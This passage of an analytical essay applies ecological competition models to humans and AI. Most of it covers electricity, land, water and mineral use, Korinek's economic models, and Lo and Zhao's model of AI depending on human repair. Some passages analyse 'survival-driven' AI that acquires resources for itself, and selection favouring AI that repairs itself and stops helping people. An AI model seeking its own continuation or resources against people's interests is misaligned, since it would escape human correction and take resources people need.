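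Low birth rates also make the evidence hard to interpret. If human numbers fall over the coming century while computing capacity rises, a graph of the two will look like the one from Gause's mixed tubes, even if people just wanted fewer children. To attribute the decline to AI, one would have to show that people would have more children if AI used less of some resource, such as land for housing or power for heating homes.

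AI's growth does not depend on resource levels alone either, because people decide how much hardware to buy. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, distinguish AI systems whose owners control their energy, maintenance and shutdown from "survival-driven" ones that would acquire resources for themselves. They think only survival-driven systems would compete with humans as a separate species, and that these are unlikely to predominate because they offer little economic value and carry considerable risk. This seems to answer the fear of rogue machines better than it answers the argument for exclusion, because a data centre under its owner's complete control still uses land and power, and the owner may outbid other people for both. Bardi adds that human choices are losing some of their influence over which AI systems spread, as developers increasingly use AI to generate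 training data and evaluate other AI.

A more basic difficulty is that experimenters measure R* on a population growing alone, and no AI population has ever grown without humans. If people stopped making, installing and repairing hardware today, the existing stock would wear out without being replaced. In the formula, μmax would be below m, which makes R* infinite. AI therefore can't yet persist on its own at any resource level, so the premise that it could outlast humans is false for now. It could become true if machines took over all the work, from mining to chip-making to repairs.

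### Humans and machines in one economy

Anton Korinek, an economist, has modelled what might happen if they did. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), a talk at the University of Virginia, humans and machines are both entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and both supply work. For machines of the ordinary kind, the stock changes from one period to the next according to

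N′ = (1 − δ) × N + X

where δ is the share that wears out and X is spending on new machines. Korinek offers several equations for humans. The one closest to ecology, which he considers relevant to poorer countries, is

N′ = min(1, x/s) × (1 + n) × N

Here x is what each person receives, s is a subsistence income and n is the growth rate when nobody falls below subsistence. If n is 1 per cent and people receive nine-tenths of subsistence, the population falls by about 9 per cent per period. Above subsistence, more income does not raise the growth rate. The equation therefore allows for a population that scarcity does not limit today but could later.

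Korinek also divided US output in mid-2018 between humans and machines. Human consumption absorbed 68 per cent, and investment, which he counted as machine absorption, took 18 per cent. Government spending, at 17 per cent, was shared between the two. (The total exceeds 100 because imports exceeded exports.) The machine share is a poor measure of what AI absorbs, since private investment includes houses and lorries. It also omits most of what AI systems absorb, which, as Korinek notes, the accounts treat as firms' running costs.

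An earlier version of the model, in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), comes close to the R* rule. Output depends on a fixed resource, such as land, and on human and machine labour, which can replace each other. Suppose humans and machines each live only on what their work earns. A person does one unit of work and needs one unit of goods, while a machine does four units of work and needs two units of goods. As workers multiply on the same land, the pay for a unit of work falls. People can maintain their numbers only while pay is at least 1, but machines can maintain theirs until it falls below 0.5. Machines therefore multiply until pay is 0.5, when people earn half of what they need. Pay corresponds to the resource level, and the R* of each kind of worker is its needs divided by its output, so the machine wins even though it needs twice as many goods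 as a person.

Unlike Tilman's equations, the model also includes machines' production of goods that people can use. When machines are unproductive, supporting them leaves fewer resources for people. Above a certain level of productivity, the land can support more people with machines than without them, although people may not actually receive the additional goods.

Korinek then supposes that machine productivity keeps growing. Human numbers and the value of human work both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

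- AI has no property rights, so that machines receive only their own upkeep and people receive everything else.
- The fixed resources behind the goods that people consume are of no value to AI.
- Human labour remains essential for making something that AI can't do without.

The condition about property limits AI's resource use, and the condition about fixed resources in effect gives humans a separate supply. A third way for humans to avoid exclusion is if their labour is still needed, but the R* rule doesn't cover this case because it assumes the two consumers are independent.

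The 2019 talk uses horses as a precedent. Horses and people lived for centuries in what Korinek calls mutual symbiosis, until tractors made horses useless in farming and the number of horses in the United States collapsed. Horses declined because the people who bred and fed them no longer needed their work, not because tractors competed with them for feed, so the case supports the worry about labour more than the worry about a shared resource. The precedent is also limited because horses, unlike people, never owned farms.

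### When AI needs people to repair it

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems of one family share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. Some recover because people restore them, and others because the family can repair itself. Each system can spend all its income on making more systems like itself, or give up part of it to provide a service to humans. Lo and Zhao call the second choice aligned. They ask which mixture of the two choices grows fastest over many generations of AI, each lasting three months to a year.

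Dependence protects people most reliably when AI can't restore itself at all. If AI activity harms people and their numbers fall, they can repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. As AI becomes scarcer, it does less harm, and people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions human numbers cannot settle towards zero. This holds even if AI isn't helpful and people aren't good at telling helpful systems from harmful ones. In one simulated run, AI expanded, people declined, AI collapsed for lack of repairs, people recovered, and AI began to grow again.

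The proof does not rule out terrible losses along the way. Populations in the model can recover after shrinking to any fraction of their former size, but a few scattered human survivors might not.

Dependence can also reward AI systems for helping people, but only if people restore the helpful ones first. Helping then works like insurance, reducing a system's income in normal times but improving its chance of being restored after a failure. Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of AI generations and helping takes a tenth of a system's income. If people judge perfectly which systems are helpful and AI has no repair capacity of its own, selection favours systems that help 20 per cent of the time. Once AI's own repair capacity reaches about a fifth of what people provide, selection favours systems that don't help at all. The incentive to help can therefore disappear while people are still doing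 most of the repairs.

Lo and Zhao describe three ways in which it could fade:

- AI systems may invest in repairing themselves. As soon as a given sum spent on self-repair buys more protection than the same sum spent on helping people, selection switches abruptly from one to the other.
- AI may outgrow the people who repair it. If human repair capacity is fixed, each system's share of it shrinks as systems multiply. When AI can also keep growing without human repairs, selection eventually stops favouring help, even with no advance in technology. This applies to repair crews more than to a software patch, which can serve every copy at once.
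- People may stop checking which systems deserve repair, because checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefit.

The last of these is the least convincing as modelled. Lo and Zhao treat the habit of checking as an inherited trait that spreads over human generations of 25 to 30 years. In practice, governments and companies could do the checking and make others help pay for it, and they could abandon it much faster than an inherited trait would disappear.

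AI may also help people too little. In the model, human numbers keep growing in the long run only if the helpful share of AI activity exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much good and harm each kind of activity does. When AI can outgrow people without people repairing it, the outcome may depend on chance. The helpful share passed the threshold within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs that differed only in when failures occurred. In those runs, human growth and helpful AI then reinforced each other.

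These percentages come from illustrative settings, and Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. A larger gap for the question of exclusion is that they assume AI activity that doesn't help people reduces human growth, without deriving this harm from the use of any resource. The size of the harm is a parameter they set directly, like α in the equations that Gause used. Their model is therefore useful for studying the effects of dependence if AI harmed people, but it gives no independent reason to think that humans and AI share a limiting resource.

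Estimates of how long AI will depend on humans differ widely. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers it plausible that within five to ten years an AI population will be able to survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In the Asterisk debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra said this was more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thought it could take 50 years or longer, according to PulseAugur's summary, *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, and pointed to the slow progress of robotics and self-driving cars.

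In the same debate, Cotra asked how many people a given AI population needs, and whether they must be experts or could follow an AI's instructions. The answer affects how much AI's dependence on humans protects them. Lo and Zhao's proof requires only that human repair capacity disappear as human numbers approach zero, so that capacity could stay almost intact until very few people were left. If a hundred thousand technicians could keep the world's data centres running, AI's dependence on them would do little to protect the other eight billion people.

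## Electricity and computing hardware

Electricity is the most obvious resource that people and AI both use, since data centres and nearby homes often draw on the same power stations. They compete for it in the ecologist's sense only if both are short of it and what one uses leaves less for the other.

### How much electricity AI uses

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. That was about 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). AI-focused centres account for only part of data-centre use, but their use grew by 50 per cent in 2025. The IEA expects that by 2030 all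 data centres will use about 950 TWh, or 3 per cent of the world total, and that AI-focused centres will triple their use.

Data centres' share of electricity use is larger in the United States. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) puts the share at 4.5 per cent in 2024 and cites a projection of 9 to 17 per cent by 2030. In Virginia it already exceeds 20 per cent. Worldwide, data centres accounted for only about a twelfth of the growth in electricity use in 2025. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).

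Efficiency gains have not held down AI's energy consumption. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But generating a video, or having a model work through a long task on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, and demand for both is growing.

Electricity limits AI in some places. Some American developers are building their own gas plants because grid connections take so long, even though the IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the load it serves. Chips, memory and finance are also scarce. AI needs all four at once, as an alga needs both nitrogen and phosphorus, so a company short of memory chips gains nothing from extra power.

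An electricity shortage usually raises people's bills without causing more deaths or fewer births. The exceptions are likely to be in poor countries, where pumps, clinics and refrigerators may stop when power becomes too expensive. The IEA reports that high fuel costs and disrupted supplies held back electricity use in Pakistan and Bangladesh in 2026. Interrupted gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz caused this, not AI, but the case shows that poorer countries cut back first when power becomes more expensive.

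### The projection of parity by 2050

Nachtrieb and Smith project that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050. They start from a share of 1.5 per cent in 2024 and a growth rate of 0.127 a year since 2015, rising to 0.15 over the last five years, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026). The starting share seems to cover all data centres, not just AI, since a calculation from the IEA's figures puts their total use at about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world total.

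If AI's use grows at a rate r and everyone else's at a rate g, the number of years until the two are equal is

t = ln(0.985 / 0.015) / (r − g)

The logarithm is about 4.2. With r at 0.15 and g at zero, parity arrives in about 2052, so the projection is roughly right if everyone else's electricity use doesn't grow. But the IEA expects world use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. That makes g a little under 0.03 and moves parity to about 2058, or to 2066 at AI's slower long-run growth rate.

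Whether the growth lasts matters more than a delay of a decade or so. The IEA's forecast implies growth of about 14 per cent a year until 2030, so the disagreement is about the decades after that. To match what everyone else uses today, data centres would have to increase their electricity use 58-fold. That would require a second power system as large as the existing one, and enough chips to use its output, which would need replacing every few years. Demand from new uses would have to keep growing faster than efficiency gains reduced it, and customers would have to pay for it all.

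Funding for data centres may run short before electricity does. The IEA notes that data-centre investment has outgrown what technology companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so its pace now depends on conditions in capital markets. Those conditions worsened in late 2026. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed a sharp fall in technology shares in November partly to worries about financing and returns on AI spending. One fall in share prices doesn't show that growth will stop, and the IEA says growth could speed up after 2030 if manufacturers clear today's bottlenecks. Still, for a projection of 25 years of steady growth to hold, growth would have to continue through many such falls.

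### Capacity auctions and household bills

The best-documented effects on other electricity users come from PJM, which operates a grid serving 67 million people in thirteen US states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a later year, and customers ultimately bear the cost. The price of a megawatt of capacity rose from $28.92 a day for the year starting in June 2024 to $325 a day, the level of a temporary cap, for the year starting in June 2028, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026).

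PJM's independent market monitor recalculated three of the auctions without the large new loads, which are mostly data centres.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Increase in plants' revenue due to large loads | Increase in capacity bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 174.3% | 1.7% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 65.5% | 1.0% |

Every plant that succeeds in PJM's capacity auction receives the same price, so demand from large loads made customers pay far more for almost the same set of plants. The market monitor estimated that, without the price cap, large loads would have raised revenue for 2026/27 by 278 per cent and capacity by 5.1 per cent. Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, reports that the monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data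 centres.

Supply is responding slowly to the elevenfold rise in price. Power Magazine reported that only about 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity succeeded in the latest auction, which is less than half a per cent of the total. Lahvis and colleagues cite a study in which new gas projects waited an average of 7.4 years between applying to connect and getting an agreement, whereas a data centre can open within two or three years. Orders for gas turbines in 2025 also far exceeded what factories could make. By April 2026, developers had applied to connect another 220 gigawatts of generation under PJM's reformed process, more than the grid's current peak demand of 156 gigawatts, although many such projects never get built.

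In the meantime, PJM's last two auctions left it 5.6 percentage points below its target of 20 per cent spare capacity, which makes blackouts more likely for everyone on its grid.

The auctions buy capacity for forecast demand, so households can pay for data centres that do not exist yet. In the summer of 2025, the large loads PJM expected in three zones did not appear, while those in two others exceeded the forecast by 12 and 14 per cent. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reports that the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM in November to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from the forecast. In a market, expected consumption can raise the price before it happens, whereas an alga can harm its rival only by actually consuming the nutrient.

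Data centres are not the only cause of the higher prices. Synapse Energy Economics' *Drivers of PJM's Capacity Market Price Surge and the DC Impact* (2025) points out that PJM had changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, which reduced the capacity they could offer. PJM had also arranged for some plants to stay open past their planned closure but left them out of the auction, so they did not ease the shortage there. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on data centres, blame the auction's design in *Full of Cold Air* (2026). They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost its customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their explanation is compatible with the monitor's, because a badly designed auction can make the same extra demand more expensive.

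Capacity is also only one part of the cost of power. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's total wholesale costs rose 46 per cent to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had examined by August. The monitor attributed 9 per cent of that total to data centres. Even if all of that 9 per cent was new in 2026, it would account for less than a third of the increase.

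### Why data centres can also lower bills

More demand can make electricity cheaper if the grid has spare capacity. Much of a household's bill pays for wires and power stations that cost about the same however much electricity people use, and a new customer shares those costs.

Watten and colleagues found signs of this in American data from 2015 to 2024. Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would bias a direct comparison of states with many and few data centres. To avoid this bias, the researchers used the length of interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and data centres follow the cables, but the plan should have little other influence on today's electricity prices once population and economic output are taken into account. They estimated that each 10 per cent increase in a state's data-centre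 capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4 per cent.

The size of the effect is uncertain. It was about half as large in data from 2019 to 2024 alone, and a test based on year-to-year changes found no effect. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies largely fund. The finding doesn't contradict the evidence from PJM, because the data end in 2024, before the first of the high auction prices took effect. Watten and colleagues also warn that supply constraints could reverse the result.

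Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if developers completed all 371 data-centre projects announced for Texas, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. With 2023 weather, household electricity costs in the model rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. With other years' weather, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new transmission equipment.

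In the model, the effect of a given amount of AI demand on households depended heavily on what else was built. Allowing new gas plants beside the data centres reduced the increase to 0.92 cents. When new plants were allowed only at existing sites, adding transmission lines as well cut the yearly investment needed from $16.7 billion to $4.5 billion.

### Rules that divide the supply

Several governments and grid operators are trying to keep data centres from drawing on the supply that other customers rely on. In July 2026, PJM's board proposed that large new users connecting after June 2027 should bring their own new generating capacity or lose power first in a shortage. According to Lahvis and colleagues, PJM would also exclude from future auctions most of the demand that lacks its own capacity, so that this demand would no longer raise the price for everyone else.

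PJM has also filed a plan with the federal energy regulator to buy 6.8 gigawatts of new capacity on contracts of up to 15 years. It says the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from the costs, as Howland reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026). Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long contracts for large users, which would keep households from paying for new power stations if the expected data centres never open. In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a White House pledge on protecting ratepayers.

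In ecological terms, a data centre with its own power station resembles a population in a separate vessel, and a rule that cuts off data centres first gives households the kind of priority that a tall tree has over a seedling for light. These arrangements divide the supply of electricity more completely than the supply of what is needed to generate it. A private gas plant still needs a turbine that a public utility might have bought, and it burns gas from the same pipelines. In the Texas model, household costs still rose when new plants were next to the data centres.

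### Chips and memory

People lived without computer chips until the middle of the twentieth century. More compute does not directly raise births or reduce deaths, so it is not a resource for the human population in Tilman's sense, and a shortage cannot by itself exclude anyone. But hospitals and waterworks depend on chips, so a severe, lasting shortage could harm people indirectly.

Compute is a limiting resource for AI. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that in March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Lennart Heim, who researches the supply of compute, said in the article that AI companies currently prefer rationing to raising prices. The chipmaker TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and customers were still asking for more. TSMC can't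 expand without limit, because a partly idle chip factory can ruin its owner.

AI and ordinary buyers compete most directly for memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and the IEA expects the current shortage of it to last until at least the end of 2027. Heim said that manufacturers lack the cleanroom space to make more, that much of the available memory will go to AI chips, and that smartphones will therefore cost more next year. This is exploitation competition, but between AI servers and phones, so people who put off replacing their phones are worse off without their survival being threatened.

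### Fixed and expandable supplies

How much AI's use of a resource takes from other people depends largely on how readily producers can supply more. For a modest change in demand,

price rise ≈ x / (s + d)

Here x is AI's extra demand as a percentage of existing demand. When the price rises by 1 per cent, producers increase supply by s per cent and other users cut back by d per cent. Watten and colleagues cite a short-run d of about 0.1 for electricity. The table shows what happens if AI adds 3 per cent to demand, with invented values for s.

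| Supply response (s) | Price rise | Reduction in other users' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 30% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 0.14% |

AI's gains come entirely from other users when supply is fixed, and almost entirely from new production when supply is responsive. PJM's supply of capacity has been close to fixed over a few years, but builders can add power stations and chip factories over a few decades, so s should be much larger over that longer period.

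This differs from the R* rule, under which a richer supply only produces more of the winner, because electricity supply responds to price. Investors build more power stations when electricity becomes expensive, whereas a chemostat's pump does not speed up when the nutrient runs low. If investors can always add electricity at, say, 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the long-run price stays near 8 cents even if AI's owners could afford 50. Anyone who can pay 8 cents then keeps a supply, however large the AI population becomes. If builders run out of sites, fuel or metals, adding more electricity will cost more, and AI's growth could then push the price towards 50 cents.

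## Land, water and minerals

Land is the clearest candidate for a limiting resource that people and AI share. Crops and solar panels both need it to catch sunlight, and nobody can make much more of it, however high its price goes.

### One hectare, used two ways

A hectare is the area of a square with sides of 100 metres. At a very sunny site it receives about 2,000 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre each year, which averages 2,300 kilowatts for the whole hectare, nights included. Solar cells turn about 20 per cent of that into electricity. A hectare fully covered with panels would yield roughly 400 kilowatts after losses to heat, dust and wiring.

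Real solar farms yield much less, because developers leave half or more of the ground uncovered so that the rows don't shade one another. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, outlined 736 American solar farms on satellite images. The typical farm produced about one gigawatt-hour per hectare per year, an average of 110 to 125 kilowatts per hectare. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, found that whole solar farms capture only 4.1 to 5.6 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them.

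USDA's *Crop Production 2025 Summary* (2026) gives a record American corn yield of 186.5 bushels per acre, or 11.7 tonnes per hectare. The other crop figures in the table come from Leger and colleagues' world averages, which give more weight to countries that produce more. The last column assumes a person eats 2,500 kilocalories a day.

| Use of one hectare | Average power | People fed |
|---|---|---|
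| Panels with no gaps, very sunny site | 400 kW of electricity | – |
| Typical American solar farm | 110–125 kW of electricity | – |
| American corn, 2025 | 5.6 kW of food energy | 46 |
| Corn, world | 3.5 kW of food energy | 29 |
| Wheat, world | 1.8 kW of food energy | 15 |

Solar farms capture about 20 times as much energy per hectare as the best corn crop. This doesn't determine who would get the land, because capturing more energy is different from being able to persist on less land, and in a market the land goes to whoever can pay more for it.

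People could use electricity to make food. Leger and colleagues calculated how much protein a sunny hectare of solar panels could supply if the electricity split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and bacteria then grew on the hydrogen and on carbon dioxide from the air. The bacteria would supply enough protein for more than 500 people, compared with 40 for a hectare of soybeans. The gain in food energy is far smaller. The 15 tonnes of protein produced each year would contain about 60 million kilocalories, enough to feed 66 people, which is not many more than the American corn would feed.

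The process is also expensive, at $4 to $5 per kilogram of protein compared with about $1 for soybean meal. The figures for bacterial growth come from laboratories. If the process became cheap, people could get food from deserts and would depend less on farmland. But they would then want the same solar panels and sunny land as AI, so their needs would overlap more.

### Panels above crops

Solar panels compete with crops by pre-emption, intercepting light before it reaches the crops, so shade tolerance does little for a crop under solid panels. Trees compete in the same way, but shade tolerance still helps them because they start as seedlings, whereas panels are installed at full height.

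Solar farms only partly pre-empt other uses of their land. In the United States, their panels would cover 25 to 50 per cent of the ground if laid flat, and some farmers grow crops or graze animals between the rows. The American Ceramic Society says that combining solar power with farming can have benefits but that there is still much to learn about it.

Bardi expects people and AI to occupy different climates. Trees beat grass by shading it, but they can't grow above the treeline, so grass survives there. Bardi suggests that a similar line could run between deserts, which suit solar panels, and the wetter regions where most people live. By this estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the world's ice-free land is poor for solar panels but decent for people.

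Evidence from existing solar farms counts against this idea. A tree can't live above the treeline, but a solar panel still works in a cloudy place, and its output falls less than one might expect. According to Leger and colleagues' fitted curve, a solar farm with 2.5 times as much sunlight produces only about 40 per cent more electricity per hectare, partly because panels work less well when hot. Bolinger and Bolinger found that American developers moved into less sunny areas as panels became cheaper. The American Ceramic Society cites modelling by the American Farmland Trust in which 83 per cent of new American solar development up to 2040 goes on agricultural land.

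Desert heat also makes computers harder to cool. In *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*, an essay that treats data centres as organisms, Korecki and Carissimo (2026) point out that the ideal habitat is both sunny and cold, since cold air provides some of the cooling for free. Solar panels and computers don't have to be in the same place, but long power lines cost money.

A government could still limit by law where developers can build. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), a study of where to put AI data centres around the world, excludes forests, protected areas and, as a cautious assumption, cropland from the land available for some kinds of power station. These exclusions are modelling choices, so they are not evidence that developers would avoid cropland voluntarily.

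### How much land data centres use now

Buildings take up a small part of the land that data centres use. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), estimated that producing the electricity for all data centres occupied 6,900 square kilometres worldwide in 2025, and projected more than 14,500 by 2030. AI accounted for about a fifth of the electricity in 2025, so its share of the land was about 1,400 square kilometres. The nine staple crops that Leger and colleagues studied cover 7.9 million square kilometres, more than a thousand times the land used to power all data centres in 2025.

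In the United States, which accounts for about half of data-centre electricity use, researchers have started to measure the loss of farmland directly. Graddy-Lovelace (2026), in *The US Data Center Boom Is Feeding on the Nation’s Agricultural Crisis*, reports from an analysis of satellite images that nearly one in five data centres operating in late 2026 stood on land farmed or ranched in 2008. More than a third of those planned or under construction displace farmland, totalling tens of thousands of acres.

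American data centres occupy little land in total. A modern AI data centre needs 500 to 800 acres, according to the agricultural economics publication farmdoc daily (2026). CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says* (2026) puts the number of American data centres at just over 1,300. If each occupied 800 acres, far more than most older ones do, they would cover about a million acres. By comparison, developed land in the United States has grown by nearly 48 million acres since 1982, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Ground Shift*, and American farmers harvested about 8 million more acres of corn in 2025 than in 2024.

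The losses can still matter a lot to a single county, particularly where a developer offers far more than a farm could earn. Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids for Land* (2026) describes a Kentucky farmer who turned down $10 million for 250 acres. Land runs short sooner in small, crowded countries. *Computing at Sea* (2026), a paper on floating data centres, cites Singapore, which paused approvals of new land-based data centres from 2019 to 2022 because it was short of land and power.

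For now, then, the overlap over land is local.

### When solar power would press on cropland

If a hectare of solar panels generates one gigawatt-hour a year, each terawatt-hour a year takes ten square kilometres of panels. The table shows how much of the nine staple crops' land the panels would cover if data centres ran entirely on solar power and all the panels were on that land. It starts from the IEA's estimate of 485 terawatt-hours for 2025. The dates use Nachtrieb and Smith's faster growth rate of 0.15 a year.

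| Multiple of 2025 data-centre use | Electricity per year (TWh) | Share of staple cropland | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 485 | 0.06% | 2025 |
| 16 | 7,900 | 1% | 2044 |
| 59 | 28,600 (all of today's electricity) | 3.6% | 2052 |
| 164 | 79,400 | 10% | 2059 |
| 1,640 | 794,000 | 100% | 2074 |

Farmers could probably make up for losing 1 per cent of cropland, since American corn yields rose by 4 per cent in 2025. A loss of 10 per cent would be much harder to make up for and would almost certainly raise food prices. So solar farms would start to compete seriously with crops for land once they supplied roughly 100 times the electricity that data centres use now, or about 500 times what AI uses now.

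Those multiples are too high in one respect, because panels produce nothing at night. The blogger Masley estimates that a reliable round-the-clock supply needs 1.5 to 3 times as many panels, plus batteries. With three times as many panels, data centres would need a tenth of staple cropland if their electricity use grew to about 55 times its present level.

Most other adjustments go the opposite way. The Sahara alone is larger than all the land under the nine crops, so developers who started there could build many more panels before using any cropland. Much cropland also doesn't feed people directly. Roughly a third of American corn becomes ethanol for cars. Panels on the land that grows this corn would produce about 12,000 terawatt-hours a year, 25 times what the world's data centres use now. Drivers would need to replace the ethanol, but a small part of that electricity could power electric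 cars.

AI doesn't have to use solar power. By Masley's figures, 80 gigawatts of new gas plants would occupy about 4,000 acres, not counting gas fields and pipelines. Those plants might supply 450 terawatt-hours a year, which would take more than a million acres of solar panels to generate. Nuclear plants also need little land. Sunlit land is therefore a substitutable resource for AI, at least until fuel runs short, but people have no large-scale substitute for it with today's farming methods.

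The last two rows of the table are only 15 years apart. If growth continued at that rate, panels would take longer to reach the first tenth of staple cropland than to cover the other nine-tenths. A large surplus of land therefore offers less protection than it seems to, though the table is no reason to expect such growth to last. At that scale the overlap would be global, because food and land-use rights are both traded across borders.

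### Water

People arguing about AI and water often confuse withdrawal with consumption. Withdrawal is all the water that a user takes from a river, lake or aquifer. Consumption is the part that doesn't return, usually because it evaporates, and so is unavailable to anyone downstream. A power station that pumps river water past its condensers may withdraw a lot of water and return nearly all of it, somewhat warmer. A data centre that cools itself by evaporation withdraws less but consumes much of what it takes.

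American data centres directly use a small share of the country's water. AgWeb's *Land Rush* gives annual American figures of 18 billion gallons for data centres, 500 billion for golf courses, 3 trillion for lawns and more than 40 trillion for agriculture. Generating the centres' electricity uses much more water than the centres use directly. Aczel and colleagues estimate that the electricity for the world's data centres had a water footprint of 4.5 trillion litres in 2025. If American centres account for about half of that, as their share of electricity use suggests, their indirect footprint is roughly 30 times their direct use, but still less than 2 per cent of the water that American agriculture uses.

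The indirect figure depends heavily on the source of power. UNU-INWEH's *UN Scientists* (2026), the press release for the same report, reports that switching from coal to bioenergy cuts carbon emissions by 70 per cent on average but raises the water footprint more than thirtyfold and the land footprint a hundredfold. A company that chose its electricity only for low emissions could therefore compete with farmers for water and land.

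Aczel and colleagues compare the 4.5 trillion litres to the basic domestic needs of more than 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa. The comparison shows how large the number is but is not evidence of competition, because water that evaporates in Virginia would not otherwise have reached Nairobi. Water is heavy and cheap, so people rarely move it far. Each river basin is more like a separate chemostat, with its own inflow and users.

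The conflict can be serious within a basin. UNU-INWEH reports that data centres in Querétaro, Mexico, are drawing on water supplies during prolonged droughts. In Uruguay, developers were planning a water-intensive data centre in 2023 when a drought emptied Montevideo's reserves and made the tap water unsafe to drink. The drought caused that crisis, not the data centre, but the shortage shows why residents objected to the project. *Data center boom threatens Texas agriculture industry* (Lozano Carver, 2026) reports that Texas farmers worry about data centres' demand for water, land and electricity.

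Data centres can replace drinking water with treated sewage, or cool with dry air, which takes more electricity, while crops have no substitute for water. The overlap in water needs is therefore local or regional, and where AI's owners can pay for dry cooling, a water shortage leads them to use somewhat more electricity.

### Copper, gallium and phosphorus

Metals, unlike food and electricity, survive being used. Copper in a cable is unavailable to others while the cable is in service, but it can be melted down and reused afterwards.

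Copper carries current in the generators, transformers, cables and servers that AI depends on. People need it for much the same equipment, including water pumps and hospital wiring. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year. If each megawatt of data-centre load needs 30 tonnes, a plausible round figure that excludes the power supply, the growth the IEA expects by 2030 would use a little over 300,000 tonnes a year, or about 1.4 per cent of mine output. Enough data centres to match everyone else's present electricity use would need nearly 100 million tonnes, or more than four years of mining. Spread over 25 years, that would be about a sixth of today's output each year.

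Substituting aluminium, which is far more abundant, can considerably ease a shortage of copper. Aluminium conducts about 60 per cent as well as copper for the same thickness but weighs much less, and power companies already use it for most overhead lines. Bardi writes that copper is rare everywhere but that anyone with enough energy can extract it from poorer rock, so a shortage of copper would partly become a shortage of energy.

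Recycling can maintain a stock of machines that has stopped growing, but it can't supply all the metal for one that keeps doubling. If purchases double every five years and servers last five years, perfect recycling of old servers would supply only half the metal for new ones. For cables that last 30 years, recycling would supply only 1/64 of the metal. Aczel and colleagues expect AI equipment to produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, and much of the metal in such waste is currently not recovered.

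Manufacturers use gallium in power electronics and some specialised chips. Refiners obtain it as a by-product of aluminium, so a higher gallium price doesn't increase supply much unless they install equipment to recover it. China produces nearly all of the primary supply and has restricted exports. A shortage of a metal like this could delay AI hardware for years, but people don't need it to survive.

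Phosphorus is the mineral that could most directly limit people. Crops need it, no other element can replace it, and farmers get most of it from mined phosphate rock. Chips use only traces, but many of the batteries that store solar power contain lithium iron phosphate. These batteries still use much less phosphate than fertiliser does. A very large solar-powered AI industry could therefore compete with farms for phosphorus as well as land, though it could switch to another kind of battery.

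The markets for these minerals are global, so one buyer's demand can raise the price for everyone. That alone doesn't make any of them a shared limiting resource. Copper and gallium limit machines much more directly than people, while phosphorus limits people much more directly than machines. Bardi imagines a future in which AI has "mined out" the Earth and people survive by recycling the ruins of an earlier civilisation. They would be poorer and probably fewer.

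### Would people and AI find a way round shortages?

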